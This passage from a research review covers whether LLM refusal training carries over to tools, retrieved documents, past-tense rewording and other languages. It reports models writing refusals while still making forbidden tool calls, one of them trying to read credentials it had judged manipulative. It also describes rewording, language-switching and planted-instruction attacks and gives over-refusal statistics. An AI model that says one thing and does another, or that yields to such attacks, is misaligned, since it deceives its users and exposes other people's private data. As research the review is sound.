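| GPT-4o | 44 | 13 |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7 | 42 |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting safeguard | 6 | 17 |
| Rewriting check alone | 14 | 6 |

The safeguard blocked about as much harm as NeMo Guardrails and refused far fewer harmless requests. With the safeguard, the system wrongly refused only seven or eight more of the 180 harmless inputs. The results are close to what two independent checks would produce. A harmful request succeeds only if it passes the rewriting check (14 percent) and then gets help in its original form (44 percent), so the expected success rate is 0.14 × 0.44, or about 6 percent. A harmless request has to avoid refusal twice, so the expected over-refusal is 1 − (0.94 × 0.87), or about 18 percent.

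This is good evidence for the two versions in the test, but the method depends on two assumptions that may fail elsewhere. One is that the main model reliably refuses harmful requests in plain English. Plain English would be a poor choice for some Grok and DeepSeek models, which were least safe in English in Zhang, Patel and colleagues' comparison of ten languages.

The rewriter also has to understand the input and preserve the harm. If it conveyed the harm in only 40 percent of requests and the main model refused all of those, the main model could still comply with the other 60 percent. GPT-4o's harmful compliance rate would then fall only from 44 percent to about 26 percent, assuming it was originally equally likely to help with both groups.

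That assumption may be too pessimistic when the same model rewrites and answers requests, because a model that can't rewrite a request often can't answer it either. But in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, small models gave harmful help with more than half of the requests whose goal they could not restate. A rewriter with refusal training might also soften a harmful request, which is why Zhou and colleagues used Google Translate for most of their rewording. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model, but they did not test the safeguard on Welsh or Tamil images, where GPT-4o understood almost nothing.

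Good descriptions can help even recent models. When Deng and colleagues replaced the photographs in their everyday conversations with descriptions written by people, 14 of the 16 models became safer and GPT-6 Sol stayed the same. Large open models gained 16.7 points on average, and proprietary ones gained 4.7. But people had chosen which details to describe, and an automatic rewriter would have to choose them itself. A word-for-word transcript of the child's question about the light bulb would leave out the one detail that matters.

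## Refusals when the model can call tools

In most of the tests so far, the model could only write an answer, but many assistants can also call tools. The developer puts tool definitions into the prompt, each with a name, a description and the parameters the tool takes. The model can then reply with text, a tool call, or both. Outside software runs the call and adds the result, called the tool output, to the conversation. Such a model can write a refusal and still make the call, so refusing also requires it to withhold the call.

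### Three changes that share a name

"The tool setting" covers three different changes, though researchers often treat it as one form. In one hypothetical case, a user of a school office's AI assistant wants to see another family's private records.

If the school gives the assistant a tool for looking up records and the user types the same sentence as in ordinary chat, the only change is that the tool is available. Even so, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found lower refusal rates in all eight models it tested when tools were visible. Developers could easily cover this change by adding tool definitions to training examples that never call the tools.

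The user might instead tell the assistant to fetch the records with that tool. In chat, the model could at worst explain how to obtain the records, but with the tool it can retrieve them for the user. This increases the possible harm as well as changing the form of the request, so a model could reasonably be stricter with tools than without them.

Harmful content can also appear in tool output. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a letter, and the letter contains an instruction to send out the records. The letter's writer has no authority over the model, so the model should ignore the instruction even if it were harmless. A test that uses this letter therefore measures whom the model obeys as well as whether it recognizes harm in an unfamiliar place. A test can separate the two by using a letter that contains dangerous facts but no instructions.

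### A written refusal next to a forbidden call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse a request in words also avoid making the forbidden tool call. They gave six leading models of early 2026 simulated tools in six regulated fields: medicines, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had two legitimate requests as controls and seven requests for restricted data, most of which included some form of pressure, such as a false claim of authority. They ran every request under three system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help. The safety-reinforced prompt also told it to check authorization before any call, while the tool-encouraging prompt also told it to call tools freely. With repeats and other variations, this gave 17,420 usable runs.

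Their main measure, the GAP, counts runs in which a written refusal accompanies a forbidden call. For a run *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the set of forbidden calls that the model attempts, and let "pii" mean that its text reveals any of the personal data planted in the tools. Then

$$\text{GAP}(x)=\mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{refusal}(x)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{pii}(x)\ \wedge\ F(x)\neq\varnothing\,\big]$$

Under the safety-reinforced prompt, 219 such cases remained, about 5 percent of the roughly 4,500 runs with a request for restricted data. Every model had some. They made up 1 percent of written refusals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest share, and 31 percent in DeepSeek V3.2, the highest. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 (79 percent) of the 266 runs in which it refused in writing.

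The GAP is a poor measure of overall safety, because a model that never refuses in words scores zero. It also rose under the safety-reinforced prompt, from 4 to 5 percent for Grok and from 4 to 7 percent for DeepSeek, although both models made forbidden calls in fewer runs. The table gives a more direct measure, the percentage of runs without a forbidden call, alongside the percentage without any call.

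| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety | No forbidden call, tool-encouraging | No call at all, neutral | No call at all, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 74 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 22 | 67 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 21 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 7 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 19 | 58 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 14 | 53 |

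Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by as little as 21 percentage points in Claude and as much as 57 in GPT-5.2. Unlike the other models, DeepSeek did best when the prompt encouraged tool use, mainly because it then made no calls at all in 35 percent of runs, up from 7 percent.

For every model, the safety-reinforced prompt raised the share of runs with no forbidden call about as much as it raised the share with no calls at all. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools. They point out that among each model's neutral-prompt runs with at least one call, only 11 to 24 percent had no forbidden calls. But this comparison leaves out the runs in which a model handled a forbidden request correctly by calling nothing, so it can't show that the six models are equally unsafe. To tell whether a model avoids forbidden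 calls specifically or tools in general, we would need to know how often it uses its tools for harmless requests.

The 219 cases may also have a milder explanation. Cartagena and Teixeira looked for refusals only in the text after the last tool call, so a model may have fetched the data, seen what they were and declined to pass them on. In 167 of the cases, the model made exactly one forbidden call. They find a single call hard to explain as exploration, but we would also expect one from a model that recognized the problem late, like the agents that refused only after a tool call in Hadeliya and colleagues' test of long inputs.

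Late recognition doesn't explain every forbidden call. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to manipulate it, but still tried to read four sets of credentials, arguing that the tools had their own access controls. The tools did have them in this run, and the software blocked the calls. Blocking didn't detectably change how often models attempted forbidden calls, though the test could have missed an effect of about 10 points.

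### The same request in chat and with tools

Every run in that study had tools, so it can't show what the same models would have done in plain chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares the two settings in five open models. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and form 768 triples. Each triple contains three versions of one request: in chat, with tools and ordinary wording, and with tools and wording that puts pressure on the model. Half of the triples are harmful.

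Their measure, *conditioned divergence*, starts from the requests that a model refuses in chat. If *R* is the set of those requests and *U* is the set of requests that lead to an unsafe call with tools, then

$$\Delta=\frac{|R\cap U|}{|R|}$$

Qwen3-14B's refusals in chat only weakly predicted what it would do with tools. In chat, it refused 75.3 percent of the 384 harmful requests, or about 289. With tools, about 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call, so Δ is 150/289, or 52 percent. Qwen made unsafe calls on about 209 of all 384 requests, so the other 59 must have come from the 95 requests it had not refused in chat, a rate of 62 percent.

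The table gives the percentages for all five models under ordinary wording. The last column is calculated from the published rates as (*u* − *r*Δ)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the refusal rate in chat and *u* is the unsafe rate over all requests.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, if refused in chat (Δ) | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 54 | 52 | 62 |
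| Mistral-7B | 44 | 35 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 17 | 13 | 24 |

In all five models, requests refused in chat led to fewer unsafe tool calls than requests that were not refused. Some refusal may carry over to tool use, or the refused requests may be more blatant. Llama's figures are the least certain, because its unsafe rate is 45 to 61 percent in other tables in the paper, which cover smaller sets of the prompts.

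Pressure in the wording raised Δ to 66 percent in Qwen and 35 percent in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other three models. Replacing a neutral system prompt with one that included safety reminders lowered Δ from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma and from 63 to 39 percent in Qwen, but only from 25 to 23 percent in Mistral.

### Differences other than the tools

The triples are less closely matched than the translations or typed images in earlier tests. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that wording and tool availability change together, because the tool versions name specific tools and the chat versions do not. Zhou and colleagues found with 370 requests that rewording alone can turn a refusal into compliance, so some of the divergence could occur without any tools. Adding a version with the chat wording and tools available, and another with the tool wording and no tools, would separate the two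 causes.

Naming the tool in a request may have little effect on whether a model makes a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote two versions of each request, one that named the tool and one that gave only the user's goal. The difference was significant in only one of six models, GPT-5.2, where naming the tool raised the share of runs with a forbidden call by 10 percentage points. Tools were available in both versions, so the comparison tests one aspect of wording, not the effect of moving from chat to tool use.

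In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models identically worded requests for bank transfers, with and without tools. In both conditions, the rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. With tools, Llama 3.1 70B broke or tried to break these rules in 12 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the type of request, and Mistral 7B did so in 0 to 76 percent. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. The abstract reports the same for Mistral, but the results section gives it violation rates of 2 to 18 percent for three types of request.

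This design controls the wording but changes what counts as a failure. A model without tools can't transfer money, so it can fail only by recommending a forbidden transfer, which is an odd response to a user who has simply asked for one. The users also mean no harm, and some of the requests require arithmetic before the transfer. The results show that stating a limit does not guarantee keeping to it, but they are weak evidence about whether models refuse harmful requests.

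The two larger studies define forbidden calls by fixed rules, so the scoring is repeatable and avoids the disagreements between judges that affect other tests. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, a rule might check whether a call requests protected data or leaves an authorization field empty. The rules flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of runs on harmless requests, too few to explain most of the divergence. But the rules score what the model attempts, which may differ from what would happen in practice. In one run, Gemma refused to fetch a patient's record and asked for the patient's number, but in the same reply called the tool with a made-up number. The call counts as unsafe, although in a real hospital it might well have found no record.

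The studies also detect refusals differently. Cartagena and Teixeira searched for set phrases in the last message of a run with tools, while Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge the answers in chat. The 79 percent for GPT-5.2 is how often the model's words and actions disagree within a run, whereas the 52 percent for Qwen is how often refusal fails to carry over from one run to another.

### When low tool use looks like safety

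Command R, the safest model in the table of triples, made few unsafe calls partly because it tends not to call tools, even for harmless requests. It called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. For harmless requests, it used tools 40 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Llama.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found a more extreme case. They gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. Fetching a page does no harm in itself, so they judged the final answer whether or not the model had made the call:

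$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{call})+P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call})$$

Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 percent of the requests, and gave harmful help every time it did. Counting only the responses with a call would therefore put its harm rate at 7.8 percent. But it also gave harmful help in 64.5 percent of the cases where it made no call, so its overall harm rate was about 67 percent (0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645). In the other six models, answers without a call added at most 12 percentage points to the harm rate.

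The models fetched fewer pages for harmful requests, but general reluctance to fetch pages can't explain this. All seven fetched the same page in at least 95 percent of cases when the user asked for a harmless summary of it. The models distinguished between the two kinds of request, but not reliably. They wrote a refusal alongside 33.6 percent of the calls they made for harmful requests, though training on plain-text refusals alone reduced such calls in some models.

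### A weaker refusal signal

To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues measured the internal activity of their five models just before each answer. They averaged it over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, and used the difference to estimate a refusal direction:

$$\hat r=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

The refusal signal for a request measures how far the model's activity extends in the refusal direction. With tools, the signal was weaker in four of the five models and showed no clear change in the fifth, Llama. Within each model, a randomly chosen unsafe run had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe run 76 to 86 percent of the time.

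To test whether a weak signal causes unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues raised the signal in the tool runs to its level in the matching chat runs. This removed 13 percent of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20 percent in Mistral, 24 percent in Qwen, 34 percent in Command R and 90 percent in Gemma, which had made only about 40 unsafe calls to begin with. In most of these cases, the model made no call rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

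Strengthening the signal further, enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls, also stopped most harmless tool use or made the models produce garbled text. A mild increase worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27 to 17 percent of harmful requests without changing harmless tool use.

The method probably did not find a true refusal direction in every model. Removing the direction lowered refusal in chat for Command R, Mistral and Llama, as it should, but raised it for Qwen and Gemma. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves answers to harmless requests largely unchanged. With better-chosen directions, restoring the signal might prevent more unsafe tool calls.

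Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and their tool calls by partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly affected the process for words. In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, the direction calculated from tool runs was close to the one from chat, which suggests that tools weaken a signal that both settings share. In Llama and Command R, the two directions were much less alike, as one would expect if the processes were more separate.

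### What tools send back

Tool output puts text from an outside source into the model's input. To test how much the source matters, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, placed the same short instructions in a user message, a tool result and other positions, and made them conflict. For example, two instructions might ask for different capitalization of field names. A model that ignored the source would follow the user's instruction over the tool's about half the time, and one that always put the user first would do so 100 percent of the time. Among answers that followed one of the two, Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the user's instruction 53 percent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 69 percent and Qwen3.5-2B with reasoning 79 percent.

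These instructions were harmless, so the results measure how much authority models give to different sources, not whether they refuse harmful requests. The results suggest that many open models give instructions in a tool result almost as much weight as instructions from a user. Research on prompt injection covers the harmful case, in which outsiders plant hostile instructions in material that an agent reads.

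In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a developer's policy at the start of the conversation took precedence less often when it was in the system message than when it was labeled text in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points across the models. The tool definitions are also in the system message, and having the policy next to them may be part of the cause. A safety reminder in a system prompt may therefore have less force than its position suggests when the model has tools.

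Retrieved pages can weaken refusal even when they contain no instructions. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3 percent of the time without documents and 7.9 percent of the time with documents labeled safe. The labels came from a filter built mainly to judge answers, so some of these documents may have contained usable details. In some of the unsafe answers, the models used information from safe documents for harmful purposes.

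In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled for this by choosing the documents themselves. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked it, or with unrelated articles. All five models were most harmful when the articles included the answer. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 41.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 6.4 percent without documents. Part of this increase comes from knowledge the articles supplied, since a model that is willing to help but doesn't know the answer will get it wrong.

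The articles that lacked the answer are the better test of refusal. Only Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers clearly more often with them, though Phi-4 did so slightly more often. Qwen refused one question when it had no documents, but when given related articles, it said they did not contain the answer and then answered from memory. Every model behaved most safely with unrelated articles, partly because the models said they could not find the information. Those refusals result from a failed search and might disappear once the search succeeds.

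The language of the request seems to matter more for tool use than the language of the page. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* gave ten models harmful requests with a web address, as in the test with Mistral-7B. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9 percent of the requests in English and 67.4 percent in six other languages. In four commercial models, the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1 percent in English to 73.3 percent in Igbo, while the rate for harmless ones stayed near 95 percent. Translating only the page had no consistent effect on how harmful the answers were. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful tool requests in English and harmful chat requests in Igbo may therefore still have to add harmful tool requests in Igbo.

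## Fine-tuning experiments that add a missing kind of input

Fine-tuning experiments give more direct evidence on this question than tests of finished models, because the researchers choose what the fine-tuning includes. The results still depend on what the starting model learned earlier.

In an ideal experiment, researchers would train copies of one model to refuse the same harmful requests, written in a different set of forms for each copy, with the same number of examples. They would then test each copy on new harmful requests, both in the forms it was trained on and in at least one form kept out of training. They would also test harmless requests in the held-out form to detect over-refusal.

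Let *H* be the harmful compliance rate in form *f*. The share of failures that the training removed is

$$D_f = 1-\frac{H_f^{\text{after}}}{H_f^{\text{before}}}$$

If *D* is about as high in held-out forms as in trained ones, and over-refusal hasn't grown, refusal has transferred. If *D* is high only in the trained forms, developers have to collect examples of each form. No experiment so far meets every condition, though two of the language experiments come fairly close.

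### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests reworded in the past tense, then tried to close the gap they found. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one 20 times as a question about how people did such things in the past. A model failed on a request if any of the 20 rewordings produced a harmful answer. GPT-4 judged that GPT-4o complied with 1 percent of the requests when asked directly and 88 percent when they were reworded.

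The 20 tries account for part of that rise, but GPT-4o failed on 57 percent of the requests on the first try. With a second judge, Llama-3 70B, the rate after 20 tries was 65 percent. Some of the answers counted as failures may also have been acceptable as history.

When questions were put in the past tense, attack success rates for other models of the time ranged from 27 percent for Llama-3 8B to 98 percent for R2D2, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 53 percent. R2D2's developers had trained it to resist one kind of machine-generated attack, but this evidently did little to protect it against questions about the past. R2D2 was also the weakest of the models on direct requests, with an attack success rate of 23 percent.

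Questions about the future worked less well, with success rates of 61 percent for GPT-4o and 5 percent for Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat questions about the past as less harmful. Tests on finished models can't distinguish between these explanations.

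They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. Every run used the same number of refusal examples, and only the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with them varied. The figures in the table are percentages, except for those in the second column, which follow from the proportions.

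| Share of refusals in the mix | Ordinary conversations | Harmful help, direct | Harmful help, past tense | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 0 | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | about 19,300 | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | about 7,500 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | about 3,500 | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | about 900 | 0 | 0 | 61 |

With 5 percent refusals, harmful compliance fell from 74 percent to zero, while over-refusal rose from 3 to 22 percent. The test had only 50 requests, so the true rate of harmful compliance could be as high as about 6 percent, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The test requests were also new to the model, so it had learned more than which specific questions to refuse.

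The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can repair a known gap. It doesn't show whether the repair extends to other unusual forms, because the test included only the one used in training. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not ask the retrained models questions about the future.

They measured over-refusal on the benchmark's own harmless requests, which cover similar topics, and not on harmless questions about the past. A model that had learned to refuse harmless questions about history could therefore have passed. The last column still gives some evidence of unwelcome transfer. Every refusal in the new training answered a question about the past, yet the models became much more likely to refuse ordinary harmless requests.

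### From English to other languages

Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought that refusal training tended to carry over between languages, unlike between tenses. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this in 12 European languages. They used 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Without it, the models gave harmful answers to 59 and 68 percent of the test requests, so earlier refusal training could do little to hide the effect of the new training examples.

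The method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Each of the 2,889 examples per language paired a harmful request with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. The table shows average harmful compliance, in percent. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

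| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| High-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In experiments by Krasnodębska and colleagues, safety fine-tuning in English alone removed 95 percent of the failures in the other 11 languages in the smaller model and 92 percent in the larger one. In the smaller model, it also worked better on low-resource languages than training on a mix of all 12 languages, with a twelfth of the examples. Krasnodębska and colleagues still conclude that English alone is not enough. Results from the larger model support this, since after English-only training it still gave harmful answers to 19.8 percent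 of requests in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak.

English was also the best single language to train on. The researchers trained the smaller model on each language separately, and the next table gives harmful compliance for five of these runs.

| Training language | Same language | Average of the other 11 | Worst of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 (Latvian) |
| French | 1.1 | 3.7 | 13.4 (Italian) |
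| Polish | 3.4 | 8.6 | 19.6 (Latvian) |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 11.6 | 18.9 (Latvian) |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 | 35.0 (English) |

Transfer was far from symmetrical. Training on English left a failure rate of 6.2 percent in Latvian, while training on Latvian left 35 percent in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues also report better transfer between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. The results for that pair support this, but training on French left a failure rate of 13.4 percent in Italian and only 1.9 percent in Slovak, which is less closely related to French. The model's proficiency in the training language seems to matter more than the language's family.

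On two outside tests of toxic output, every set-up ended below 5 percent, down from about 20, with little to choose between them.

The experiment tested only weakly for over-refusal, even though its training data contained no harmless requests. The same omission led to heavy over-refusal in Zbib and colleagues' experiment. Krasnodębska and colleagues checked general knowledge with a multiple-choice test, where scores hardly changed, and checked answers to 50 everyday writing tasks per language. Those checks would detect a model that refused everything, but not one that refused a harmless question about a dangerous subject.

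### Leaving one language out

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) started with models that still had their original refusal training. They looked for internal units that were active together when a model refused harmful requests, then trained only the parameters connected with those units in English, which were less than 1 percent of the total. In one comparison, they used either English training data alone or English data with translations.

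On MultiJail, the set of 315 requests that Deng and colleagues collected, Gemma-2-9B's rate of harmful compliance, averaged over several languages, fell from 12.3 percent to 3.9 percent after fine-tuning on English data and to 2.3 percent after fine-tuning on multilingual data. Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.4 percent after fine-tuning on English data and 8.3 percent after fine-tuning on multilingual data.

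It is unclear whether Qwen's 23.4 percent shows a failure of transfer, because the paper gives the untrained model's rate on MultiJail as 15.2 percent in one table and 28.1 percent in another. English training may therefore have raised the rate or lowered it. On a second set of requests, Qwen's rate fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent after training on English data alone.

The choice of which parameters to train also made a large difference. When Miao and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen's parameters, apparently on the same multilingual data, the model still gave harmful help with 24.5 percent of the MultiJail requests. If that figure is right, including the languages in the training data was not enough to stop Qwen from giving harmful help.

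In a further test, which comes closer to the ideal design, the researchers left out each of five languages in turn, trained Gemma on the rest, and then tested it on the missing one. The table gives harmful compliance on MultiJail.

| Held-out language | Before training | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Nepali | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| Afrikaans | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Hungarian | 9.2 | 4.4 |
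| Bengali | 13.0 | 7.3 |

Training on the other languages lowered the average failure rate from 10.1 to 3.9 percent, a 62 percent reduction. How closely the languages are related again explains little of the difference in improvement between them. Nepali and Bengali belong to the same branch of the Indo-European family, and each was in the training data when the other was held out, but Nepali improved much more.

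Over-refusal stayed low in the models trained on all the languages. On the XSTest questions, which are in English, it fell from 0.8 to 0.4 percent in Gemma and rose from 1.6 to 5.6 percent in Qwen. The models also refused fewer than 1 percent of multilingual general-knowledge questions, though such questions rarely prompt refusals. A stricter check would use harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the held-out language.

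### Sixteen languages without refusal examples

*How I Aligned Your Model* includes that check in the largest of these experiments. Its dataset, MSafeTemp, starts from harmful English requests. A language model replaces the words that make each request harmful with labeled slots, translates the remaining template, and fills the slots with terms in the new language. Filling the same slots with harmless terms produces harmless requests with nearly the same wording. The training data cover 44 languages. The main test covers 60 and is built from a separate set of 200 requests.

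Before any training, the researchers ran this test on leading open models. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmful help, original English | Harmful help, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |

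Olmo gave no harmful help with the 200 English requests but did with nearly one in seven of the translated ones, so a test only in English can be misleading. Qwen3.5's rate was close to zero in both cases, so a current model need not have a large gap between languages. Its over-refusal rate was low here but reached 17 percent on a second set of requests. GPT-OSS was equally safe, but it refused almost a third of the harmless requests.

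These over-refusal rates are probably all too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels they checked. The two columns for harmful help are also not strictly matched, because the English requests kept their original wording while the translations came from filled templates.

The training experiment used smaller models, which were trained first on demonstrations and then with DPO. About 10 percent of the demonstrations were refusals of harmful requests, and another 16 percent were helpful answers to harmless requests from the safety data. Most of the rest was general instruction data. The next table shows compliance with harmful requests in the 43 training languages other than English and in 16 languages left out of the new training. Apertus is an open model from a Swiss research initiative.

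| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

Training removed 88 or 89 percent of the failures in the trained languages and 78 to 87 percent in the languages left out of training. The test requests were also new, so refusal carried over to new requests and new languages at the same time. This is the best evidence so far that developers do not need refusal examples in every language.

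After training, the models did just as well in held-out languages with no close relative in the training data as in those with one. Bosnian, for instance, is nearly the same as Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is close to Portuguese. Apertus failed on an average of 1.4 percent of requests in Armenian, Basque, Georgian, Irish and Welsh, which have no close relative in the data. The average was also 1.4 percent in Belarusian, Bosnian, Catalan, Galician, Luxembourgish, Nepali and Urdu, which do. In Llama, the two averages were 1.7 and 1.8 percent.

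The exceptions were two African languages, Zulu and Hausa. In Apertus, harmful compliance fell only from 12.4 to 9.7 percent in Zulu and from 11.1 to 6.9 percent in Hausa. The training data included Swahili, which is related to Zulu, and harmful compliance in Swahili was only 1.4 percent after training. Perhaps the model's weaker knowledge of Zulu limited the transfer.

Including a language in the training did not guarantee success either. Amharic was included, but Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8 to 23.1 percent. One possible reason is that Olmo had looked safe only because it could barely answer in Amharic, and the fine-tuning taught it to.

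The training affected over-refusal differently in each model. In Apertus, over-refusal fell in both the trained and held-out languages. In Olmo, it rose from 2.7 to 19.8 percent on average, and the increase was larger in the trained languages. Llama's results were closest to the pattern expected from imperfect transfer. Its over-refusal stayed almost level in the trained languages (4.6 percent before, 4.8 after) but rose from 4.0 to 6.8 percent in the held-out ones. The training also lowered Llama's score on a test of mathematical word problems from 84.0 to 68.5 percent.

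*How I Aligned Your Model* does not compare these runs with training on English alone, so it can't show how many of the 44 languages were necessary. It does include a public version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the European refusal data of Krasnodębska and colleagues, this time starting from a model with its refusal intact. That version gave harmful help with almost none of the MultiJail requests, even in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are far from any language in its new training data. A dozen European languages may be enough, or the model may have begun to refuse too much. Its over-refusal rate in those three languages would help distinguish the two explanations.

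### From chat refusals to tool calls

In a small pilot on a different kind of gap, Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the examples contained a tool definition or a tool call. They then repeated their test with 296 harmful requests that were not in the training data and compared how often each model fetched the web page. The table gives the percentages. Before fine-tuning, all seven models had fetched the page for at least 95 percent of harmless requests.

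| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 50.7 | 99.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 | 29.7 | 94.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 | 28.4 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 | 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the first three models, fetching for harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while fetching for harmless ones stayed above 94 percent. Among the others, Llama-3.2-3B used the tool less for harmless requests, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using it, and Qwen began repeating the tokens that start a tool call. Nawal and colleagues treat the last three as failures of the training recipe and exclude them from their comparison. They ran each model with only one random seed, so a second run might group the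 models differently.

Even the three successes have another possible explanation. Training on 160 conversations without tools could make a model less inclined to use tools for anything. Suppose that a request has a tendency *z* to trigger a call, and that the training lowers this tendency by the same amount *s* for every request:

$$P(\text{call})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z-s)}}$$

For Hermes-3, the rates before training correspond to a *z* of about 1.7 for harmful requests and 5.7 for harmless ones. An *s* of 2.6 lowers the rate for harmful requests from 84.5 to about 30 percent, as in the experiment, but lowers the rate for harmless ones only from 99.7 to about 96 percent, slightly above the measured 94.9 percent. The rate for harmless requests started so close to 100 percent that even a large general reluctance would barely lower it. This account fits the other two models about as well.

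The pilot therefore shows that text-only training can change tool use, but not that the models applied what they had learned about harm. A control run with only the 80 harmless conversations would help to show whether they did. So would testing harmless requests for which a model fetches only 70 or 80 percent of the time, because a general reluctance to fetch would then be visible.

Hermes-3 is another developer's fine-tuned version of the same Llama model that underlies Llama-3.1-8B, yet its rate fell almost three times as far as Llama-3.1-8B's. The effect of adding refusals seems to depend on the fine-tuning that came before.

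### Why the language results disagree

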